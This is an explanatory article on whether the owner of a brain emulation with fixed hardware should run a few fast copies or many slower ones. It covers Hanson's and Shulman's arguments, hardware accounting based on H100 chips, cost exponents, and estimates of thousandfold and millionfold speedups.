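# Running brain emulations faster or running more of them on fixed hardware

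## What it means to run a brain emulation faster or to run more copies

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces the brain's internal workings and, through them, its thinking. An emulation of a chemist would remember the chemist's training, hold the chemist's opinions and approach problems the way the chemist does. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but economists and technologists have argued for more than thirty years about what the owner of an emulation would do with it, because a program, unlike a person, can be copied and run at different speeds. Running more copies or running them faster takes more computing hardware, so an owner with a fixed stock of computers has to choose between a few fast emulations and many slower ones.

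"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the original, however it produces them. An emulation must produce them through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that there is none.

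In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared building an emulation to moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can do that without understanding the program, as long as they understand the language it is written in. The builders of an emulation would likewise need a good enough model of each small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, and a record of how the units in one real brain connect and what state each is in. They would not need to know why that arrangement produces a good chemist, but without knowing this they could not easily redesign it to produce a better one. *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), a book-length forecast of a society of emulations, still assumes that owners could make only a limited set of tweaks, which leaves speed and number as the main things to adjust.

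### Copies, speedup and subjective time

At any moment, an emulation is a very large record of the current state of every unit. Hanson supposed that the hardware would have extra wiring to copy this record into a second machine while the first kept running. The second emulation starts with the same memories as the first, but the two diverge as they have different experiences. Starting a new copy this way is called forking, and a copy is any one running instance with its own memory state. A new copy needs no childhood or training, but after the fork it learns nothing from the other copies unless they tell it.

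An emulation advances in small steps of brain time, and the program doesn't fix how long the computer takes to run each step. If the computer simulates a second of brain time in a millisecond, the emulation has the same thoughts in the same order, but a thousand times faster. The speedup, s, is subjective time (time as the emulation experiences it) divided by wall-clock time (time as measured in the outside world). At s = 1,000, an eight-hour working day takes 29 seconds of wall-clock time, and the emulation experiences a thousand years in one calendar year.

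The rest of the world does not speed up with the emulation. Hanson noted that ordinary computers would seem slower to a fast emulation and that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger. At s = 1,000, an emulation waits almost three subjective hours for a human colleague who takes ten seconds to answer a question. It waits six weeks for a calculation that takes an ordinary computer an hour, and nineteen years for a laboratory test that takes a week. The owner can pause the emulation so that it does not live through the wait, but the result arrives no earlier.

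### The budget rule

Let the hardware budget, B, be the number of emulations that the owner's computers could run at human speed. Suppose also that cost is proportional to speed, so that an emulation at ten times human speed takes ten times the hardware. If the owner runs n copies at speedup s and uses all the hardware, then

n × s = B.

With B = 1,000, the owner could choose any of these:

| Copies (n) | Speedup (s) | Subjective years per copy in one calendar year | Total subjective years | Wall-clock time for one copy to live ten subjective years |
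|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 10 years |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 37 days |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.7 days |

Every row has the same total years of thought, but the rows differ in how many of those years run in sequence. In one calendar year, the single fast mind can think for a thousand years, with each year building on the one before. Each of the thousand slow copies thinks for only one year, so together they cannot finish a problem that takes ten years of successive steps within that calendar year unless they find a way to divide it.

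If the hardware an emulation needs rises in proportion to its speed, one fast emulation can do better than many slower copies even at work that divides perfectly. Suppose one of a thousand candidate designs works, and each takes a subjective year to check. A thousand copies running at normal speed, with one design each, all finish at the end of the year. A single emulation running a thousand times faster checks a design about every nine hours, finds the working one about halfway through the year on average, and can use what it learns from the early failures.

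Running a single emulation faster has several drawbacks besides the waiting described above. Hanson expects minds to grow inflexible with experience, so that within a few subjective centuries they can no longer compete with younger ones. At s = 1,000, three centuries pass in 110 days. The owner could go back to an earlier saved state, but that state would lack everything the emulation had learned since. A lone mind also has nobody to argue with at its own speed. Running copies only partly solves this, since a thousand copies of one chemist begin with the same blind spots. Hanson wrote in 1994 that such sameness might hold back a family of copies in creative work. An owner who runs several emulations can reduce the sameness by scanning several people.

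Hanson thinks the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed over a wide range of speeds. This assumption must fail at high enough speeds, because signals take time to travel.

### How the question developed

In the 1994 essay, Hanson, who then called emulations "uploads", expected the most dramatic consequences to come from copying. He thought the population of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them, and that wages would fall. He was less enthusiastic about speed. The first emulations would work among people and on physical processes tuned to human speeds, so running much faster might not be worth the cost of the hardware. He expected this to change once whole communities of emulations settled on the same higher speed.

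The choice between speed and copies came up more directly in November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) described rival projects racing to make emulations cheap, and expected the faster emulations to go to priority work such as improving emulation software and chips. Carl Shulman, who later wrote on emulations for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that a project could spend computing power "on both speed and on instances". He asked Hanson to imagine spending a hundred years studying the relevant work in eight hours, then splitting into a million copies at a thousandfold speedup. Studying for a hundred years in eight hours requires a speedup of about 110,000. Under the budget rule, a million copies at s = 1,000 need a budget of B = one billion.

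Shulman's Overcoming Bias post, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, contains a small model of the research in which knowledge is the number of researcher-years spent so far. Knowledge grows at a rate equal to the stock of hardware times the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. In this model, one mind at s = 1,000 adds as much knowledge in a calendar year as a thousand minds at human speed. Because this makes the rows of the table interchangeable, an owner cannot use the model to choose between them.

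In *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2013) recalled that when he first heard of emulation as a teenager, he found it interesting but not hugely important, partly because thinking speed did not seem to him a major limit on coming up with good ideas. By 2013 he thought this view greatly undersold emulation, but his reasons mostly concern saved states and parallel runs. An owner could save a person's state at their creative best and give it an hour with each of many problems. To explore an uncertain assumption, the owner could assure some copies that it is true and others that it is false, so that no copy has to keep both possibilities in mind. Experimenters could run trials in which the treatment group and the control group are the same person. Kaufman traced most of these ideas to Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, which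 he dated to 2010. They are good arguments for running copies, but he largely left open whether faster thinking brings good ideas sooner.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* gave the subject some of its vocabulary, such as "kilo-em" for an emulation running at a thousand times human speed, which he takes to be the typical speed. He expects speed to vary by job, with managers and programmers running fast because a fast worker can coordinate more tasks, while slower workers do fewer tasks but do them better. Yet he argues that speed alone should not raise economic growth much, and that it matters more that factories can produce workers as quickly as they produce machines. This argument is about a whole economy, so it does not settle what one organisation should do when it wants one result by a certain date.

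### Why the first owner would care

The choice between running emulations faster and running more of them matters most to a state or firm that has emulations before anyone else, because its lead may be short. Hanson doubted that the leading project could be much more than a year ahead, because news of a success would attract money and technical information leaks easily. Shulman disagreed, pointing out that militaries have kept many secrets for long periods when the people involved supported the aim. If Hanson is right, an emulation running at human speed can do only about a year of successive thinking before rivals catch up, however many copies run alongside it. Only a faster emulation could do more in that time.

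Its hardware would be limited too, though how limited is very uncertain. Shulman supposed that a government could hand over a large share of the nation's server farms, enough to run many millions of copies at human speed. The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) gives a far lower number for present-day chips. Its central estimate is that one emulation at human speed needs 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors or their equivalent, so all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, and one percent of them could run 20. On those figures, the budget of B = 1,000 in the table would take half the world's supply.

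Hardware will have improved by the time anyone has an emulation to run on it, and Hanson expected the first project to quite easily find software savings of several orders of magnitude. But James Miller, another participant in the 2008 exchange, guessed that the first emulation might need ten seconds to think as much as a person does in one, even on hardware worth billions of dollars. That would be a speed of s = 0.1 on a budget of B = 0.1. An owner with that budget has no spare capacity to divide between speed and copies until costs fall.

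### Where the field stands in 2026

No one has built an emulation of a human brain or a complete emulation of any animal's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. No method has yet recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in any organism's brain. Fruit fly models are among the most advanced, and one from Berkeley in 2024 uses the actual wiring of the fly's 140,000 neurons. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that this model reproduced feeding and grooming reasonably well, but most of the virtual brain was silenced and the model did not reproduce flying or learning.

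In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, at 1/120th of real-time speed for about five minutes of brain time. The team had to extrapolate the wiring from an MRI scan a million times too coarse to show single cells, so the result simulates brain-sized activity but is far from an emulation of any particular person. According to the LessWrong memo, most existing models also keep the strengths of their synapses frozen, and an emulation with frozen synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could form no new memories. An emulation that could not learn would be of little use to a research project, even if it ran for a thousand subjective years or as a thousand copies.

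Forecasts of the first human brain emulation differ by decades. Schons's optimistic estimate is the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, though he allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, wrote in May 2026 that human emulation is likely a few decades away, with the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish possible in three to eight years. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a late 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists, who were more sceptical. Their median estimates were 2045 for a roundworm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. At most about one in ten of those contacted replied, so the sample may not represent the field.

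Some of the doubt is about whether a human being could run on different hardware even in principle. *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience* (Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,657 neuroscientists, and only about 35% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run in different physical substrates.

The newest announcements do not bring human brain emulation closer. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?* (2026), which presents a review led by a Warwick researcher, describes a full map of the synapses in a human brain as far beyond what is technically and economically feasible today. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported in November that Stanford has begun a "digital brain" project, for which scientists plan to collect data over five years.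 The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes the aim as a predictive model built from non-invasive imaging, which cannot resolve single neurons.

Advanced AI could shorten the wait, but opinions differ on how much. Schons doubts that it would speed up the whole process, because much of the work is physically handling brain tissue. The LessWrong memo estimates that even if superintelligent AI did everything except the physical steps, the process would take six months at the very optimistic minimum and realistically more than a year.

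Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, built from data on many brains, without any particular person's memories or personality. An owner who wanted a thousand copies of one gifted weapons designer, or that designer running at a thousand times human speed, would have to wait even longer.

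## What extra copies and extra speed each cost in hardware

The budget rule n × s = B counts hardware as a single quantity, but an emulation needs processors to do the arithmetic, memory to hold the state of the brain, bandwidth to move that state between memory and processors, electric power, and cooling. Extra copies and extra speed use these resources in different proportions, and an owner can run out of one while another is idle.

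Extra copies and extra speed differ most in how much memory capacity they need. Most of a brain's state is in its roughly 170 trillion synapses, and the computer has to keep a record of each one. Running an emulation twice as fast means updating those records twice as often, but it doesn't add any records. A second copy needs a second full set, because each copy changes its own synapses as it learns. Language models are different because their weights stay fixed in use, so one stored set can serve many conversations at once.

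| Resource | Adding a second copy at the same speed | Doubling the speed of one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Doubles | Doubles |
| Memory capacity | Doubles | No change |
| Bandwidth between memory and processors | Doubles | Doubles |
| Traffic between chips | Doubles | More than doubles |
| Power and cooling | Doubles | About doubles with more processors, up to eight times with a faster clock |

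### The accounting for one emulation

The LessWrong memo that put one emulation at 20,000 H100 chips contains a worked estimate of these quantities. LessWrong's *Whole Brain Emulation* index page lists it under the username djbinder, dated 28 April 2026. The author says the ideas in the main text are their own but credits most of the appendices, which hold the detailed hardware accounting, to Anthropic's AI model Claude. Nobody has published a review of the figures. Readers can check most of the sums from the stated inputs, and those sums are correct, but there is a doubt about bandwidth that matters for the choice between copies and speed.

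The estimate starts from the more complex of two scenarios that Zanichelli and colleagues analysed. In it, the computer models each neuron as five connected compartments with their own ion channels, and each synapse as a connection that strengthens or weakens for a few seconds after use. Each tick covers 0.1 milliseconds, so a second of brain time takes 10,000 ticks. If the computer updates everything at every tick, a neuron takes 3.45 million operations (additions or multiplications) per second and a synapse takes 80,000. Each neuron has about two thousand synapses, so synapses account for 98% of the total, which is 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. An H100 chip can do about 67 trillion operations of the required kind per second, so the arithmetic alone would need 209,000 chips.

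Memory bandwidth would be a much worse problem. The computer would have to read 16 bytes for each synapse 10,000 times a second, or 27 million terabytes per second. An H100 reads about three terabytes per second, so this would take nine million chips. Even if clever placement of the data cut the reading tenfold, it would take 900,000. Storing the records would take only 34,000 chips, since they total 2,700 terabytes and each chip holds 80 gigabytes.

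Nearly all of this reading and arithmetic is wasted, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second, so nothing happens at a given synapse in more than 99.9% of ticks. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, using a formula to calculate how its state has decayed since the last update. This takes about 100 operations per signal. At one signal per second, the arithmetic for synapses falls 800-fold.

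The total falls much less, because the neurons' voltages change continuously and the computer still has to update them at every tick. Those updates take 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so event-driven updating cannot cut the original total by more than a factor of about 47. djbinder expects a saving of 10 to 50 times after allowing for scattered memory access and messages between chips. The lower end is easier to defend, because no published benchmark covers sending signals between tens of thousands of chips.

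Zanichelli and colleagues are more optimistic, writing that the requirement falls by "several orders of magnitude" even if the computer updates the neurons at every tick. That does not fit the neuron and synapse costs in the memo, which djbinder took from the data files of their report. They do warn that managing huge numbers of events could cancel the savings in a densely connected network, and that most simulation software for graphics chips still lacks event-driven functions.

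They are also more optimistic about existing machines. They conclude that a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 H100s, could run a human brain in this scenario, and they put its theoretical peak at 100 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. That peak relies on circuits that multiply dense blocks of numbers. A brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, so djbinder counts only the chips' general-purpose circuits. By that count, 100,000 H100s supply 7 to 13 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, depending on numerical precision. Real-time emulation with updates at every tick needs about twice the lower figure and slightly more than the higher one.

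Both of Zanichelli and colleagues' scenarios leave out the long-term changes in synapses that store memories. The memo includes them, which roughly doubles the memory per synapse and the amount of arithmetic. It then offsets part of this increase by storing numbers at half the usual precision and, in two of its three cases, by deleting the weakest synapses (pruning).

| Case | Operations per second at human speed | Memory | Chips needed for the memory | Chips needed for the arithmetic | Rental per hour |
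|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 10¹⁸ | 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | 7,700 | $80,000 |
| Moderate pruning (central) | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 2 petabytes | 20,000 | 4,600 | $40,000 |
| Heavy pruning | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 1 petabyte | 10,000 | 2,300 | $20,000 |

The rental prices assume $2 per chip per hour. The central estimate of 20,000 chips depends on pruning synapses, which nobody has validated in a detailed brain simulation. An owner unwilling to prune an emulated weapons designer would have to plan for 40,000 chips. If the variables that control learning need full precision, the unpruned state would grow to about 4.5 petabytes and require about 56,000 chips.

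### Why the first few-fold of speed may be nearly free

In every row of that table, the chips that hold the brain's state can do four or five times the arithmetic that running at human speed requires. Engineers call such a system memory-bound, meaning that its owner has to buy more chips to get more memory even though some of the arithmetic capacity goes unused. A system that runs out of arithmetic capacity before memory is arithmetic-bound.

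On memory-bound hardware, an emulation can speed up without more chips until it uses all the idle arithmetic capacity. A second copy needs another 20,000 chips from the start. Copies forked from the same person could save a little memory by sharing the addresses that record which neurons connect to which, but these take up only four of about twenty bytes per synapse.

On the central estimate, a million H100s have room for 50 emulations, so B = 50. At human speed, those emulations do 50 subjective years of thinking per calendar year and use less than a quarter of the chips' arithmetic capacity. At s = 4, they do 200 subjective years per calendar year on the same chips. Matching that at human speed would take four million chips.

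Above s = 4 the hardware is arithmetic-bound, so running emulations faster means running fewer of them. The owner could run 25 emulations at s = 8, ten at s = 20, or one at s = 200, and the total would stay at 200 subjective years. (This ignores signal delay, which djbinder thinks limits present-day chips to about s = 5.) The budget rule holds only in this range. Below s = 4, slowing the emulations down reduces the total amount of thinking without making room for more copies.

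An emulation costs $40,000 per subjective hour at human speed and $10,000 at s = 4. Both prices are far above the $200 per hour that djbinder assumes for a senior knowledge worker, so no one would rent these chips to do work they could hire a person to do. The difference between the two prices matters to an owner who needs the thinking sooner than people can do it, or who needs one particular person's thinking.

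Bandwidth may limit the free speed sooner than the memo suggests. According to the memo, bandwidth is no longer the limit once the simulation is event-driven. But if a chip's 80 gigabytes of memory are full of synapse records and each synapse receives one signal per second, the chip has to read and rewrite all 80 gigabytes every second, which makes 160 gigabytes of traffic. The chip's peak bandwidth is about 3,000 gigabytes per second, but the records for any one signal are scattered across the memory, and the memo's estimate for scattered access is only 10 to 30% of the peak. That leaves 300 to 900 gigabytes per second, enough for a speedup of between two and six. At three signals per second, the memo's more conservative average for the whole brain, the speedup drops to between 0.6 and 1.9. In that case there might be no free speed, and some owners would need extra chips just to reach human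 speed.

The result also depends on how much detail the model of a neuron needs, which nobody knows. With the simplest common model, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, neurons would need so little arithmetic that only bandwidth would limit speed. They mention that a faithful model might need hundreds of compartments per neuron. With 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at human speed, or 230,000 chips. Memory would grow much less, because most of it holds synapses. Arithmetic would then be the limit even at human speed, and every increase in speed would require more chips.

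Estimates of the total arithmetic vary even more. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, which Zanichelli and colleagues cite, gave a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second. The figure of 20,000 chips assumes one choice of model and corresponds to one point in this range.

Machines also differ in their ratio of memory to arithmetic capacity. El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory and can do 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. On the memo's central figures, it would have enough memory to hold two or three emulations and enough arithmetic capacity to run about three at human speed. That leaves little capacity to run them faster, although El Capitan's rating is for high-precision arithmetic and it could do more operations per second at the lower precision the memo assumes.

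Chips designed to imitate neurons are short of synapses rather than arithmetic. Hala Point, a system at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. Matching the human brain would take about 75 such systems for neurons, but more than 1,300 for synapses.

Over the long term, computers have gained arithmetic faster than memory. Zanichelli and colleagues find that between Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 and El Capitan, arithmetic grew about 42,400-fold while memory grew 540-fold. If that continued, future hardware would have even more idle arithmetic that could be used to run emulations faster. However, processors can only use it if data reaches them in time, and bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic. Every two years, peak arithmetic has grown about threefold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links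 between chips 1.4-fold. Over ten years, those rates compound to roughly 240-fold, 10-fold and 5-fold. The extra speed available on future machines without more hardware will probably depend on the ratio of their bandwidth to their memory capacity, with additional arithmetic making little difference.

### More processors or faster processors

Once the idle arithmetic capacity is in use, an owner can speed up an emulation by spreading it over more processors, so that each updates fewer neurons per tick, or by raising the processors' clock frequency, so that each does more operations per second.

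Raising a chip's clock frequency increases its power use disproportionately. A chip's switching power is proportional to its frequency times the square of its voltage, and a higher frequency generally requires a higher voltage. If voltage has to rise in proportion to frequency, doubling the frequency doubles the work but uses eight times the power. Real chips don't follow this rule exactly, because some of their power use does not depend on the clock. Still, no chip that runs at two gigahertz could run at a thousand times that frequency.

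Heat adds to the problem. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so the 20,000 chips of one emulation draw up to 14 megawatts before cooling. Adding chips spreads the extra heat over more surface, while a faster clock produces it in the same small area. Copies can also run in separate buildings, each with its own power supply, but the parts of one fast emulation have to stay close together because distance delays the signals between them.

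In a LessWrong discussion, one participant proposed that a data centre should run one emulation at s = 1,000 rather than a thousand at human speed. The essayist Gwern objected that processors become less efficient the faster they run, which is why some owners run them below their rated speed, and that a thousandfold speedup would therefore cost far more than a thousand times as much. The other participant replied that the proposal did not need fast clocks. Even if there were only one type of processor with one fixed clock speed, an owner could speed up an emulation by giving it more processors, since a brain's nearly one hundred billion neurons can be divided among many of them.

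This is a good reply to the point about clocks, because each chip in the memo's central case handles about 4.3 million neurons, which leaves plenty to divide. But Gwern also argued that dividing the brain further eventually stops helping. With about one processor per neuron, the processors would spend nearly all their time waiting for signals from one another, and any parts that could run without waiting would amount to separate brains. The proposer had assumed that an emulation would start on relatively few, powerful processors, but was no longer sure the easy gains would last after learning that specialised machines already contained a hundred million artificial neurons.

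If the clock speed is fixed, running an emulation faster also increases the traffic between processors. Another participant pointed out that a neuron has many connections, so each processor might need data from most of the brain at every tick. In that case, doubling both the processors and the speed would quadruple total traffic, because twice as many processors would each need that data in half the time.

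The proposer answered that signals in a brain travel at only tens of metres per second, so if the owner cuts the brain into small cubes, with one processor for each, a processor needs to exchange data only with the six neighbouring cubes. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the owner uses eight times as many processors to run the emulation eight times as fast, each cube has an eighth of the volume and a quarter of the surface. Its processor does the same amount of arithmetic per second as before, but twice as many signals cross the cube's surface per second. Total traffic therefore grows 16-fold for an eightfold speedup. At s = 1,000, each processor would handle ten times as much traffic per second as at human speed, for the same amount of arithmetic.

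### The cost exponent

A single number can express how steeply cost rises with speed. Let the hardware that one emulation needs be proportional to s^α, where α is the cost exponent. A budget of B then supports

n = B / s^α

copies at speedup s, and together they do n × s = B × s^(1 − α) subjective years of thinking per calendar year. When α = 1, this is the budget rule. When α is below 1, faster emulations produce more thinking in total, and when it is above 1 they produce less.

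The mechanisms above suggest different values. Traffic between neighbouring cubes grows as s^(4/3), and traffic between all processors grows as s². The power for a faster clock grows as s³. With B = 1,000, they give:

| Cost exponent α | What would cause it | Copies at s = 10 | Total subjective years per calendar year at s = 10 | Highest speed with one copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic alone | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
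| 4/3 | Traffic between neighbouring cubes | 46 | 460 | 180 |
| 2 | Traffic between all processors | 10 | 100 | 32 |
| 3 | Power for faster clocks | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Each row assumes that its resource is the only cost. In practice an owner pays for all of them, and a cost that starts small but rises steeply becomes the largest only at high speeds. If links between chips account for 1% of the cost at human speed, and their traffic grows as s^(4/3) while everything else grows in proportion to s, they still account for less than a tenth of the cost at s = 1,000. If the traffic grows as s², they account for about 90%, and the emulation costs roughly ten times as much as the budget rule predicts.

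The exponent therefore varies with speed. It is close to zero while the hardware is memory-bound, close to one while arithmetic is the main hardware requirement, and above one where traffic or clock power dominates. Hanson calls the highest speed at which cost is still nearly proportional to speed the "top cheap speed". An owner who goes beyond it gets longer sequences of thought but less total thinking, and the exponent determines how much less. Going from human speed to s = 10 reduces the total by a little over half at α = 4/3 and by nine tenths at α = 2.

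On memory-bound hardware, speeding up an emulation from human speed to four times that requires no extra chips, but it does use more electricity. An owner who is content with human speed could turn the clocks down and save power.

### How slow an emulation is worth running

Memory also limits how slowly emulations can usefully run. In 2015 Hanson asked AI Impacts, a research group, for figures on the brain's memory and arithmetic so that he could estimate how slow the slowest emulations in *The Age of Em* would be. Grace (2015) explained his reasoning in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*. An emulation running at half the speed of another needs about half the arithmetic but the same memory. Slowing down therefore saves money as long as arithmetic is most of the cost, but stops being worthwhile when memory is most of the cost.

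An emulation's hourly cost can be modeled as m + a × s, where m is the cost of its memory, a is the cost of its arithmetic at human speed, and s is its speed as a multiple of human speed. Memory and arithmetic cost the same when s = m/a, and halving the speed from there cuts the total cost by a quarter. At a tenth of m/a, halving the speed saves less than 5%, though the emulation does half as much thinking. Hanson thought the slowest speed that makes sense is the one at which the two costs are similar. Since the prices of memory and processing had fallen at similar rates, he expected their ratio in 2015 to be a rough guide to the ratio decades later.

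An estimate based on figures from AI Impacts puts the slowest emulation speed between one hundred-trillionth and one millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth. Grace calculated that an emulation running at the middle speed since the universe began would have experienced about a year.

The memo's figures lead to a very different answer for present-day chips. An H100 comes with its memory and processors in one package, so an owner cannot buy the same memory with less processing power. Slowing an emulation below about s = 4 therefore saves some electricity but does not reduce the number of chips needed. By Hanson's reasoning, the slowest economical speed is then above human speed, unless the owner can store the emulation's state somewhere cheaper while it is not running.

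Ordinary data storage is much cheaper. At the memo's price of about $20 per terabyte per month, keeping a two-petabyte saved state costs $40,000 a month, the same as one hour on 20,000 chips. If the owner runs an emulation for one hour each month at s = 4 and stores it the rest of the time, storage and running each make up half of the bill, excluding the cost of loading and saving. The emulation then averages about 1/180 of human speed. This is several thousand times faster than the top of Hanson's range, a gap that probably reflects how widely estimates of the brain's arithmetic and memory differ.

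## Where the estimates of thousandfold and millionfold speed come from

Hanson expects the cost of an emulation to stay nearly proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. djbinder, who wrote the LessWrong memo, expects an emulation on present-day chips to reach only about five times human speed. Most of the gap comes from their different assumptions about the computer.

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because writers are estimating different speeds. One is the highest speed that physics allows at any cost. Another is the top cheap speed, beyond which cost rises faster than speed, and it is normally below the physical limit. The third is the speed worth paying for, which may be lower still because some work gains little from a faster worker. Hanson's millionfold figure is an estimate of the top cheap speed, and his figure of about a thousandfold is an estimate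 of the speed worth paying for.

### How Hanson gets to a million

In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson makes two calculations, one about how fast signals travel and one about how fast a circuit can compute what a neuron does.

Nerve fibres in the human brain carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. That is 1.25 million times faster than the fastest fibres and 300 million times faster than the slowest. Hanson rounds the lower figure to one million and uses this range to estimate the maximum speedup if signal delay is the only limit and the hardware is the size of a brain. Hardware half as wide could run twice as fast.

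Only the lower end of the range is a safe guide, because an emulation has to deliver all its signals on time, even those that use the fastest fibres. At a hundred million times human speed, a brain-sized machine could deliver the slow fibres' signals on time, but a signal that travels at 120 metres per second in a biological brain would take 80 times as long as it should. A machine with the size and layout of a brain therefore cannot run faster than about s = 1.25 million without distorting the timing of some signals.

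The calculation about circuits starts from the time a real neuron takes to react, which is usually at least 20 milliseconds. The fastest circuits Hanson cites, from 2010, switch in 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), about 13 billion times faster. A computer needs many steps to work out when a neuron fires, so Hanson supposes that a parallel program could do it in 10,000 of these cycles:

10,000 × 1.5 picoseconds = 15 nanoseconds

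20 milliseconds ÷ 15 nanoseconds ≈ 1.3 million

The figure of 10,000 cycles is Hanson's supposition. He argues that quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles, but he does not describe one that emulates a neuron. If such a program needed 100,000 cycles, the speedup would be 130,000-fold.

He concludes that speedups of at least a million "seem feasible" if energy and cooling are cheap enough for owners to profit from the fastest circuits. Otherwise, he writes, the top cheap speed could be lower.

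A millionfold speedup is already four fifths of the limit that signal delay sets for a brain-sized machine. That makes it questionable as the highest speed at which cost is still proportional to speed, because builders would have to pay for ever denser packing and better cooling as they approached the limit. A smaller machine would have a higher limit but less surface through which to remove heat.

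### Why Hanson expects a typical speed of about a thousand

In the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em*, Hanson puts the typical emulation near a thousand times human speed. A later chapter, *Variations*, narrows this to within a factor of four, or 250 to 4,000 times human speed. Hanson bases the estimate on the economy he expects emulations to create, not on circuits or nerve fibres.

Hanson thinks the emulation economy would double in size about every month. He bases this on how long present-day factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and on how growth rates rose in earlier eras. Jobs change as an economy grows, so workers' training goes out of date. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he said that an emulation running at a thousand times human speed experiences a subjective century in the month the economy takes to double, and then roughly needs to retire. (A month at that speed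 is about 83 subjective years.) Slower emulations' jobs would change before their careers ended.

Signal delay is a reason not to run emulations at much higher speeds. Hanson calculates that emulations running at 1,000 times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay, which still lets them work with people across a city. At 1,000,000 times human speed, the distance shrinks to 15 metres. He expects typical speeds to fall slowly as cities of emulations grow and signals take longer to cross them.

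Some jobs would still justify higher speeds. Hanson thinks a very fast individual or small team might spend a subjective lifetime on one software system. He also expects firms to finish more large projects on time by speeding up the emulations working on whichever part has fallen behind. That is closer to the situation of a government or company that wants one result by a certain date.

The first owner of an emulation would have no cities of emulations to work with, and the economy would not yet be doubling every month, so Hanson's thousandfold estimate is not a forecast of how fast that owner could run an emulation, or would want to. Hanson says the present economy doubles about every 15 years, and fitting a hundred-year career into that time takes a speedup of only about seven. He expects the first emulations to run near human speed and most of them to move to a much faster common speed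 early on.

### The figures other writers use

Shulman's thousandfold speedup is an illustration. In his 2008 Overcoming Bias post, he imagines a secret project that needs computing power and approaches a few dozen billionaires and chief executives. To prove it has succeeded, the project has an emulation running at s = 1,000 immediately write complex, original text on any subject requested. Shulman gives no calculation to show that this speed is possible, and his main argument relies instead on millions of copies at human speed.

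Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a calculation for the millionfold figure in a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He compared the fastest nerve fibres, which carry signals at 150 metres per second, with light, which is two million times faster. He argued that physics would allow a brain to compute a million times as fast as a human one without being smaller or colder. Such a brain would experience a year every 31 seconds. His argument concerns the highest possible speed and does not cover what the machine would cost.

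A millionfold increase in speed may not produce a millionfold increase in results. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) leaves open how much an intelligent machine would gain by investing in faster computers, more computing power or better algorithms. In its most pessimistic scenario, each new generation of faster chips accomplishes little more than the one before, because the easy discoveries have already been made.

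In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used two speeds to illustrate what faster emulation would mean. An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. In a note, Bostrom also argued that the millionfold speed is physically possible, using comparisons much like Yudkowsky's.

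Six years earlier, Bostrom had written more cautiously about speed in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap he wrote with the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008). They mostly ask when computers could run an emulation in real time. They write that early emulations are likely to run slower than a brain if computing power is the bottleneck. But elsewhere they expect even early emulations to run close to real time, because researchers tend to choose models that fit the computers they have.

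They also calculate how far apart the processors can be. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres per second takes about a millisecond to cross the brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so processors running an emulation at human speed can be up to 300 kilometres apart without causing longer delays than the brain's own. The maximum distance shrinks in proportion to speed, to 300 metres at a thousand times human speed and 30 centimetres at a million times. If signals travel at half the speed of light, the last figure becomes 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a brain. This agrees with the lower end of Hanson's range.

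### From a million down to four

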